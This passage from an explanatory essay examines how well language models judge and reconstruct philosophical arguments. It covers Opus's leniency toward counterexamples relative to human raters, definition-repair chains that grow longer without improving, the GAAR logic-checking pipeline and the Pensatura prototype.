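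On 60 counterexamples from early rounds, Opus accepted 60% and the human raters accepted 32% on average. Opus was more lenient in 96 of its 108 disagreements with individual raters. These figures imply that Opus rejected about 13% of what people accepted and accepted about 47% of what they rejected. If a developer used these verdicts as a reward, a policy would often receive credit for counterexamples that fail. The human verdicts aren't a firm standard, though, because the kappa between pairs of raters ranged only from 0.10 to 0.38. The kappa between Opus and the human majority was 0.42.

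Continuing the process didn't produce better definitions. In chains that alternated between three models for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. The later repairs often addressed problems that didn't exist, and many just added exceptions to the definition. Showing the models the earlier rounds didn't help.

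A valid counterexample is therefore strong evidence against a definition or a universal principle, but the absence of one is only weak evidence in favour, since the models may have failed to find one. The method is also less useful for arguments like A's and B's, which concern how well some evidence supports a conclusion. A single person who refused the machine for an odd reason wouldn't refute either argument.

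### Testing whether the conclusion follows

Another approach is to write out an argument's premises and have a program test whether they imply the conclusion. Kierans and colleagues compared reconstructed arguments with an answer key, but a logic program needs no key. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, present a system called GAAR that works in several steps:

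1. A language model looks for fallacies in the text.
2. It rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, adding any premises that the text leaves unstated.
3. It translates the list into logical formulas, and a program tests whether the premises imply the conclusion.
4. The program removes premises that no proof of the conclusion uses.
5. The model translates the formulas back into English.
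6. A judge model checks that the result represents the original accurately, includes every necessary premise and has no unnecessary ones.

If a check fails, the model tries again. Arguments with formal fallacies are exempt from the logic test, because a faithful version of them should be invalid.

In the researchers' evaluation, every reconstruction from GAAR passed the logic test, compared with 80.8% of those from GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. The two were about equally faithful, with a judge preferring GPT-5.2's version in 48.8% of comparisons, not counting ties. The judge agreed with people in 89.5% of such comparisons.

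The logic program's test doesn't depend on whether an argument is familiar, so it can't impose a novelty penalty. But passing the test proves much less than it seems to, because most arguments outside mathematics don't claim that their premises guarantee the conclusion. GAAR makes them valid by adding a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". C would then include the premise "if most reasonable people value reality, hedonism is false", and its conclusion would follow. A's inference to the best explanation would become valid in the same way, so both would pass and the test wouldn't show which was better.

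The reconstruction is still useful because it shows which premises to check. C's bad inference is easy to miss in a fluent essay, but when it is stated as a separate premise, a judge is more likely to ask whether the same reasoning would apply to wealth. For B, the added premise would be that refusals from people who rejected the set-up are weak evidence about the case Nozick described. Someone still has to decide whether each of these premises is plausible, and a language model may again rate the familiar-sounding ones higher. About 41% of the premises in the researchers' dataset of 3,175 reconstructed arguments were implicit, so much of what a judge evaluates may also be the reconstructing model's own wording.

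*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that tries to keep these questions separate. It records each argument's premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. Other arguments can defend or attack that claim, so a critic could accept all of C's premises and attack only the step to its conclusion. The proof-checking language Lean tests the arguments that the system has formalised. The description comes from the developers and doesn't measure how good the arguments are. Clay is asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success.
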